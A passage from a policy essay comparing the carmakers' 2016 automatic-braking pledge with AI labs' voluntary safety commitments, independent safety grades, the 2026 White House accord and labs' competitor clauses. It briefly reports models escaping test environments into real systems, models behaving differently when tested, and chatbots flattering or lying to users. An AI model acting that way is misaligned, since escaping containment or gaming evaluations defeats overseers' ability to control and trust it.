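In 2016, NHTSA estimated that the pledge would save three years. IIHS reported that the agency also believed at the time that a rule could not realistically apply before 2025. Taken literally, the three-year estimate was too low, since the rule will apply at least six years after the makers met their main target in August 2023.

However, NHTSA started work on the rule later than on the pledge. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, a little under eight years before the 2029 deadline. If the agency had begun in March 2016 and taken equally long, the pledge would have saved hardly any time, because a rule would have applied from about January 2024, less than six months after the last makers met their target.

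Given NHTSA's record, an AEB rule begun in 2016 could well have missed 2025. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), which draws on a Congressional Research Service report, Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late. Three years is therefore a reasonable guess for how much sooner the pledge delivered basic AEB.

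Safety groups complained instead that the pledge set a weak standard and gave NHTSA an excuse not to write a strong one. In January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned for a binding rule. NHTSA rejected the petition a year later, citing the pledge and its own ratings programme. This is good evidence that the pledge delayed a rule.

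The industry later supplied some evidence for the other half of the complaint. In its petition against Standard 127, the Alliance argued that NHTSA's 2023 tests proved little because makers had designed those cars only to meet the 2016 pledge. If so, the pledge's low standard was still holding back car design seven years later. That can't be true of every maker, because the Corolla far exceeded the pledge's requirements and brakes in general improved while the pledge was in force.

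A rule as strict as Standard 127 was probably not feasible in 2016. Even in NHTSA's 2020 research, no vehicle met all of the requirements that the agency later adopted. The United States more likely gave up a moderately strict rule, roughly like Europe's.

European law applied to new designs from July 2022 and to every new car from July 2024, about a year after the American makers met their main target. But it set a much higher minimum standard. At 25 mph, a car that meets the European standard stops before it reaches a stationary car, while one that barely meets the American pledge can hit it at 15 mph or more. The European law also covers pedestrians and cyclists. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) adds that the law required lane-keeping, warnings for drowsy drivers and a system that prompts drivers to slow down when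 they exceed the speed limit.

Europe's example weakens the claim that regulators had to choose between a fast pledge and a slow rule. It does not show that the United States could have matched Europe's timing, because NHTSA has to defend its rules in court against the companies that must follow them, which European regulators have to do much less often. The American industry recommended the European standard only after NHTSA had proposed something stricter.

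### Air bags by order

The air bag is the best test of what a mandate can do for a feature the market has rejected. After General Motors gave up on air bags in the 1970s, almost no new car in the United States had one. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either air bags or automatic belts in all new cars by model year 1984. The Reagan administration repealed the order in 1981. Most carmakers had planned to comply by installing automatic belts that owners could detach and leave off, and NHTSA concluded that the rule might do little good.

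State Farm, an insurer that stood to pay for the injuries, challenged the repeal. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, mainly because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring air bags alone. Under that decision, a US agency needs good reasons and evidence to repeal a rule, just as it does to issue one. NHTSA can therefore weaken Standard 127 only if it explains why its earlier evidence was wrong or no longer applies, and Congress's 2021 order prevents it from dropping AEB altogether.

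A new order in 1984 phased in air bags or automatic belts between model years 1987 and 1990. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws, so carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. Too few of the laws met the conditions, and the order stood, but belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about half by 1990. Some of the order's benefit therefore came through the belt laws that carmakers had backed to avoid the requirement.

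Less than 1% of new cars had air bags just before the phase-in, so much of their return can be credited to the 1984 order. The order doesn't account for the whole increase, because makers could have complied with automatic belts alone. Buyers' dislike of those belts accounts for the rest. In 1991 Congress required air bags for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. Most new cars already had them by the mid-1990s, so the law mainly ended the use of automatic belts as a substitute and ensured that pickups and vans, where air bags had spread more slowly, got them too.

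Air bags reduced drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 30%, and NHTSA credits them with saving more than 50,000 lives by 2017. But the mandate also did harm. The government's test used an unbelted dummy in a 30 mph crash, and makers fitted air bags powerful enough to restrain it. In minor crashes, those air bags killed more than 290 people, many of them children or small adults sitting close to the dashboard. NHTSA changed its test in 1997 to permit gentler air bags, and such deaths became rare.

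Unlike a design mistake by one carmaker, a mistake in a compulsory test can end up in every new car. The history of air bags is a good reason to take the industry's warnings about false braking seriously, even though carmakers have an interest in exaggerating them.

### Stability control and the last three cars in ten

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. NHTSA compared crashes of the same models before and after makers added it, and found that it cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs. Congress ordered a rule in 2005, NHTSA issued it in April 2007, and every new light vehicle had to comply from September 2011.

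Stability control was already spreading before the rule required it. About 29% of vehicles in model year 2006 had it, and makers' own plans would have raised that to about 71% by model year 2011. The rule therefore directly added the remaining three vehicles in ten, though the prospect of a rule may have influenced those plans too. When NHTSA justified Standard 127, it noted that stability control and rear-view cameras had each reached only about 70% of vehicles while the agency promoted them through its ratings.

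That argument suggests that a joint pledge can accomplish more than ratings alone. It doesn't show that automatic emergency braking (AEB) needed a mandate to become common, because AEB had passed 70% before any rule existed.

The stability-control rule went from order to full compliance in six years, partly because NHTSA wrote a test that most existing systems could already pass. The agency had little need to force companies to develop new technology, so the industry had little to oppose. A rule for heavy trucks and buses took just over three years to go from proposal to final text in June 2015, compared with about seven months for light vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking*. Mandates, like pledges, can involve a choice between speed and strength.

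### Why the regulator stopped forcing technology

Standard 127 is unusual because NHTSA had largely stopped issuing rules of this kind. Congress created the agency in 1966 mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to adopt safer technology, but by the mid-1980s it had largely abandoned that work and was ordering recalls of defective cars instead. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* traces this change to the agency's early defeats.

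Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame for NHTSA's retreat from rulemaking on the courts. Companies can challenge a rule before it takes effect, when the agency has only tests and forecasts to defend it with. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that NHTSA could force new technology but sent back its air-bag rule because it specified the crash dummy too vaguely. A recall is easier to defend because NHTSA can point to a part that has failed on the road, and judges supported the agency in such cases. Congress followed the courts' lead, and the Reagan administration's policy of relief for business reinforced the retreat.

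NHTSA therefore shifted towards recalls, which it could win in court, whether or not they did the most good. A recall can make a company fix a faulty brake, but not add automatic braking to a car that never had it. In 1991 Congress began ordering specific rules, starting with air bags. The AEB pledge fits the "collaboration" in Mashaw and Harfst's title, since it let NHTSA get a new feature into cars without defending a rule in court.

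Scholars disagree about how general this problem is. In testimony to the Senate, Coglianese describes a continuing debate over "ossification", the idea that legal hurdles have made agencies reluctant to write rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents the car system more favourably, as an example of agile regulation that can support both safety and innovation. American carmakers do not need approval before they sell a new design, so they could offer automatic brakes long before NHTSA had a test for them, but this did not help people who bought cars without the brakes.

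What happened to Standard 127 fits Mashaw and Harfst's account well. NHTSA tried again to force technological advances in 2024, the industry sued within nine months, and the agency now proposes to delay the deadline. The agency also has fewer people to defend or revise its rules, with 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

One remedy is negotiated rulemaking, in which the agency drafts a rule with companies and other affected groups before proposing it. The Eno Center argues that this makes lawsuits less likely and gives regulators better technical information. Negotiation might have settled the argument over 6 mph bumps. But the companies involved usually know the most about the technology, and they have good reason to prefer a test they already pass, as they did in 2016.

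The history of car safety rules suggests that, for any fast-changing technology, rules work best for spreading what the leading firms already do. The stability control rule went smoothly for that reason. Forcing firms to do something new takes longer, and it requires a legislature that will insist on it and courts that will accept forecasts as evidence. Regulators also need to revise the tests regularly, or a mistake like the one with air bags can stay in force for years.

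Timing is harder for AI because frontier labs replace their models within months, while Standard 127 will take almost eight years from Congress's order to its deadline, or almost ten if NHTSA extends it. Recalls, which NHTSA fell back on when its rules failed, would also be less useful for AI. A carmaker can repair a brake after the first few accidents, but an AI model's first serious failure might be a catastrophe, and a lab can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

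## How AI labs have kept their safety pledges

AI labs have made three rounds of joint safety promises to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Most of what they promised happens inside the labs, so outsiders usually have to rely on what the labs choose to publish. The carmakers' braking pledge was easier to check, because regulators could count the cars that had the feature.

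### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would start keeping the commitments immediately and continue until laws covered the same issues.

The White House's text was three pages long and did not say how much of anything was enough. To find out what the companies had done, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. One question, for example, is whether a company lets only the staff who need a model's weights get at them. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can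 run the model without the company's safeguards.)

A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024, so news reports, leaks and outsiders' analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

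| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make neither |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
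| Attack their own models to find flaws ("red-teaming") | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk the text names |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

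The study gives two averages for protecting weights, 17% and 23%, which differ only because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. Its text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but its score tables give Palantir full marks. This commitment has the lowest average either way.

The 92% score for labelling is also inflated, because the researchers gave the points to companies that make no audio or images and so have nothing to label. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Most of those eight help run an industry group that already had a technical standard for labelling, so they had a specific standard to adopt.

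The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's members would probably have scored well without it, since they have the most advanced models and the most staff working on them, but its published guidance on meeting such commitments may have helped. Several of the low scorers mostly use other companies' models, so promises about securing model weights had little to do with their business.

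### What a low score means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without publicizing it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could do everything else it had promised and still score badly.

Which explanation is more likely depends on the commitment. A company that pays outsiders to find flaws needs to advertise the rewards to get reports, so the eight companies that show no sign of such a scheme probably don't have one. Security is different because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Even so, Anthropic could say that it has a programme for detecting disloyal staff without revealing how it works, and other companies could do the same.

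A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The commitment did not say how companies should protect children, so the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step. They were stricter with some claims that companies made about themselves. Salesforce, for instance, got no point for citing its existing reward scheme for reporting security flaws, because it did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

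Scores also don't measure what the promises changed. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers, but only five reported safety evaluations, which might put customers off. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies mostly disclose what helps them sell.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. Nobody was responsible for monitoring whether companies followed through or for informing the public. MIT Technology Review had to write to the first seven signatories to find out what they had done after a year, and six replied. Anthropic later set up a web page that lists each of its promises alongside what it has done. The company is still assessing itself, but outsiders have specific claims to check. The researchers suggest that every company should be required to publish a similar report,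 for example six months after signing.

Another weakness of the July 2023 version was that it covered only models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4. A company could therefore sign it and release a series of slightly weaker models without the commitments applying to any of them. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

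Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Outsiders could easily check whether each company met this deadline. In its framework, each company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, the company promised not to develop or release the model at all.

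Nine of the sixteen companies had published a framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs by the time of the Seoul summit, and the South Korean company Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, much like the carmakers that added automatic brakes in the last two years before their own deadline. Their timing suggests that a deadline can prompt companies to act even when there is no penalty for missing it.

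By the deadline, Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft framework, which applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months but missed that second deadline in May 2025. The company released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and published the final framework in August. If the draft counts, ten of sixteen companies met the first deadline.

The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, a Chinese lab now called Z.ai. None was among the twelve companies METR listed in December 2025 as having a framework. Some have published general policies on responsible AI, so the count depends partly on what qualifies as a framework for severe risks. Some of these omissions matter more than others. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, whereas Mistral and Zhipu were building large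 general-purpose models and releasing their weights for anyone to download.

A company can publish its safety framework on time and still be accused of breaking the Seoul commitments. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called it experimental. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and more detail after that. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Signatories agreed to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but the text doesn't specify when a company must publish its test results or whether an experimental release counts, so neither side can prove its case from it. A simple rule requiring companies to publish the results on the day the public gets access would have settled the dispute.

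It is even harder to check what the frameworks lead companies to do. If a lab decided that a model had stayed just below a threshold, outsiders would need the test results and some assurance that the tests were good to know whether the lab was right.

### Grades from outside the industry

Independent scorecards are meant to fill part of this gap. The most prominent is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which says it wants to create "reputational pressure" to offset commercial incentives. The index comes out twice a year, and the July 2026 edition covers nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the ranking draws on public data and information from the companies. Reviewers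 give letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

The leading labs' safety scores hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute, and the 2026 scores from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
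| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |

Changes this small may reflect different reviewers or questions as much as different conduct by the companies. Companies lower in the ranking moved more. The Future of Life Institute reports in its 2026 edition that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

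According to Axios, the index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. All four have published frameworks, so they still pass the simplest test of the Seoul promise.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these grades. eWeek points out that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs, because they combine technical risk assessment with matters such as governance and transparency. A company could therefore improve its grade by explaining itself better, without changing its models. Also, only five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), so the reviewers knew more about some companies than others.

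The institute is also a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, warned alongside the 2026 grades that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The insurers that fund IIHS have an interest in car safety too, but IIHS grades cars by crashing them and measuring the results, and a carmaker that disagrees can run the same test. An AI company that disagrees with its C can only dispute the reviewers' reasoning, some of which involves values. For example, the reviewers flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm, which not everyone would call a safety failing.

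More importantly, the index grades how responsible a company seems, not whether it kept its pledges. A lab that kept every pledge could still get a C if its pledges were modest. The grades are therefore most useful for ranking companies and spotting unannounced changes.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments, did not sign. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

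The accord does have a text, which Trump posted on his social media site, though apart from the signatures it takes up only about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
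- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The phrase about hacking was prompted by recent disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had got out of test environments and into real systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

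The external auditor is the accord's main advance on the 2023 commitments, which let companies be the only judges of their own compliance. But the accord does not say who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might assess controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is still valid. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

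The auditors' findings go to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers involves telling the public. In that respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, one of which required public reports. A board committee can protect shareholders from a reckless manager, but it is less likely to block a profitable risk to the public.

The accord had no dates at first. On December 3, 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

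| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

As of early December 2026, none of these deadlines had arrived, so it is too early to say whether the labs have kept the accord. Outsiders should soon be able to tell whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may wait much longer to learn what the auditors think, because the audits have no completion deadline. The last item is also less firm than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim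 to" have the committee meet.

The task force is the nearest thing to an official monitor. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, helps lead it. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It is building a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents, and it has warned them that it will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". However, it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

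Existing law may make the accord partly enforceable. The day after the signing, Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the FTC was investigating the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The scope of the investigation is unknown. But if a company falsely tells the public that it follows the accord, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, which would make the promise more than morally binding. This could also encourage companies to promise little and in vague terms, because they would then have less to fear from the FTC.

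### The AI pledges beside the braking pledge

The carmakers all kept their promise on automatic emergency braking (AEB), and the AI companies' record is mixed. The pledges themselves were also very different:

| | Braking pledge, 2016 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable target | 95% of each maker's vehicles | None | A published framework, with contents left to the company | A team, an auditor and a board committee, with standards left to the company |
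| Deadline | September 2022, or September 2025 for heavier vehicles | None | February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Outside test | IIHS track test | Red-teaming by outside experts, with no pass mark | None required | An auditor that the company hires |
| Named yearly results | Yes, from NHTSA and IIHS | None | None | None |
| Cost of keeping it | Modest | Low for most items | Low to publish a framework, possibly very high to follow it | Low to hire an auditor, unknown if the auditor finds a serious problem |
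| Who signed | Twenty makers with over 99% of the US market | 16 companies | 16 companies, then four more | Six companies |

Comparing the AI companies' 53% with the carmakers' perfect record would be unfair, because the carmakers had more than six years, while the first White House signatories had been bound for only 17 months when the study's evidence ended. Seventeen months after the carmakers announced their terms, fourteen of the twenty still had AEB on fewer than half their vehicles. Seven of the sixteen AI companies scored below 50%. The two percentages measure different things, but the AI companies' early record is not obviously worse than the carmakers'.

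Unlike the AI companies, a slow carmaker had a fixed target and a deadline, and its figure appeared in a public table every year. The AI companies had said they would start immediately. That gave nobody a date on which to declare that they had failed, though it sounds more demanding than a distant deadline. Nobody published a second set of figures for them a year later, as NHTSA and IIHS did for carmakers, so companies with low scores had less reason to worry about the next set.

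The labs did best on the pledges that most resembled the carmakers'. Labelling had an industry standard that companies could adopt. The Seoul framework had a deadline, and five companies met it days early. Few companies could show that they had kept promises with neither a standard nor a deadline, such as protecting weights or empowering safety teams. This pattern fits the idea that a pledge's design affects whether companies keep it, though companies may also accept precise wording mainly for things they already plan to do.

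Cost probably matters as much. Adding AEB cost a carmaker some money on each vehicle and gave it something to advertise. Publishing a framework is even cheaper, but following one could mean holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs, and a leading lab that did so might lose billions of dollars and its lead. No carmaker ever promised to stop selling a profitable car because its brakes weren't good enough. The promise to pause is more like the European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide, which also required them to forgo sales they wanted to make. The carmakers missed their target, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers say four leading labs have weakened their promise to pause.

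### Where the comparison fails

By 2016 automatic emergency braking (AEB) was a mature technology with an established test, so negotiators only had to agree on how many cars would have it and when. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are still being developed, and experts disagree about what should count as passing. Testers can fairly easily check whether a model can answer exam questions about viruses, for example, but finding out whether its help would let a novice succeed in a laboratory is much harder.

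Unlike automatic brakes, an AI model's safeguards also face criminals who try to defeat them and share what works. A filter that stops every known trick on release day may fail a month later without any change to the model. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The pass mark for carmakers' braking systems could stay the same for ten years, while the tests in an AI pledge would need revising every few months.

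Researchers were also able to check the brakes against millions of real crashes, but no such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks. If a pledge set the wrong test for that danger, years might pass before anyone noticed. A numerical target could then do harm, as the government's air-bag test did, so labs have a reasonable case for not yet promising a fixed score on dangerous capabilities.

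That case covers only part of what they pledged. Companies have for many years paid outsiders to report software flaws, restricted access to valuable files and watched for disloyal staff. A lab can publish its safety results on the day it releases a model without waiting for better science. All of these could go into a pledge like the carmakers', with a yes-or-no target, a deadline and a yearly table that names each company. Wang and colleagues' 30 questions are a rough draft of such a table, but the wording would have to be tighter, because two careful scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

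Security would need a different kind of check, because companies can't safely publish the details of their protections. An auditor could inspect a lab's protections in private and publish only whether they met a common standard. The accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors, who could do this if the signatories agreed on one standard and let the auditors announce the results.

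## What AI labs share and what they compete on

AI labs copy one another's safety policies, belong to the same industry association and have tested one another's models. They also compete for customers who want a model they can trust. Anthropic argues that this competition encourages labs to copy one another's safety policies, a process it calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's own history is the main evidence for and against that argument.

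### The argument for a race to the top

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), they reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful labs helped to build it, so careful labs should be among the leaders. They also reasoned that if a careful lab succeeded, its rivals would see that its practices worked and adopt them.

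An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had set out to prove that a careful lab could also prosper, and wanted safety to be "something on which AI companies compete". Customers are one source of pressure in this account, but a lab known for safety may also find it easier to hire researchers, and a government can cite the lab's practices to show that a rule is workable.

The race to the top is partly a theory that safety features start as differentiators and become baselines, as automatic emergency braking did after Volvo introduced it. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.

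### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier lab. Thirteen organisations had a safety framework by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the British research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Lab | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
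|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver, Magic | Later in 2024 | 9 to 15 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | August 2025 (draft in February) | 23 |
| Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab | By October 2025 | Up to 25 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best evidence that labs imitated Anthropic, because they published their safety frameworks before any company had signed the Seoul promise to do so. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence on them. In 2023, the British government had asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Dubach suggests that the three labs' frameworks may look alike because all three faced similar pressure from regulators. The five companies that published in February 2025 were meeting the Seoul deadline, so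 we can't infer much about competition from their timing.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a different objection in an April 2025 post, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. He accepts that competition can improve safety, but argues that it does not ensure that every lab is safe enough. When a model flatters its users or lies to them, customers complain and the lab hurries to fix it. This happened the week of his post, when OpenAI's chief executive promised same-day fixes to ChatGPT's behaviour. But competition can also work slowly, as when Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

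Adler's second point matters more than the 17 months Meta took, because even if Meta had taken only three, a lab that never published anything would still be free to release a dangerous model. Adler also notes that Anthropic has not claimed that a race to the top is enough alone. The quick fixes have limits too. In May 2025, Adler tested whether OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT's flattery and found the results "extremely weird".

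Publishing a framework costs little, so the spread of an actual safeguard is a better test of whether labs copy each other's safety measures. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers, separate programs that read a user's request and the model's answer and block help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to build them and that some other companies have since added similar ones. OpenAI did so in July 2025 for its ChatGPT agent. The classifiers mostly protect people other than the customers and sometimes annoy customers, so their spread is evidence that labs will copy a safeguard that few customers would pay for. However, OpenAI's own framework already called for such protections once a model became capable enough, so OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic. Anthropic also described the cost of its safeguards as reasonable, so their spread doesn't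 show that rivals would copy an expensive one.

### Clauses that let a lab match a weaker rival

Labs can copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards. Anthropic's first framework let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any rival that passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied references to rivals' models in six companies' frameworks. The wording below was current in October 2025.

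| Company | Operative words | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels "may be adjusted" | For example, if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
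| Meta | A threat "would not occur without this particular model" | A model reaches the critical threshold only if this is true |
| Microsoft | "marginal capability uplift" | Microsoft compares its model with available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | "material 'uplift' in excess of" existing research or tools | Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks count only this extra help |

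The first three clauses let a lab reduce its protections. The other three affect whether a model counts as dangerous, since a model adds less danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording may not refer specifically to competitors' models.

Anthropic and OpenAI give much the same reason for their clauses. If a criminal can use an equally capable model with no safeguards, a careful lab adds little harm by dropping its own. Both attached conditions. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI said it would announce the change, stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues suspect that labs also worry about the cost of safeguards that rivals don't have, though no lab says so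 in its framework.

To use such a clause properly, a lab would have to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Each of these is hard to establish. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, so a lab may underestimate them, and it has a commercial reason to do so.

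Even with perfect information, the argument that the harm would happen anyway often fails. An attacker may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it hard to switch to. The attacker may also get more from two unprotected models than from one, if the models are good at different things. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and a second such chatbot puts its own users at risk too. Williams and colleagues also give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model would roughly double the chance.

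Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose six labs lower their safeguards in turn, and each accepts a 5% rise in the total risk as too small to matter. The risk ends up 34% higher, although no lab's decision looked reckless. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, has warned of this kind of "risk creep".

A competitor clause resembles the threat in the two-lab example, "if you skip, I will skip too", so it might deter a rival that fears an industry-wide disaster. But when outsiders bear the damage, the rival has little reason to be deterred, and the clause can let the least careful lab lower the standard for the rest. This adds to Adler's objection that competition does not bind the worst lab.

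### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original framework, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with a third version that makes no such promise.

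Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they were poor evidence for persuading other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and says no one can currently achieve it.

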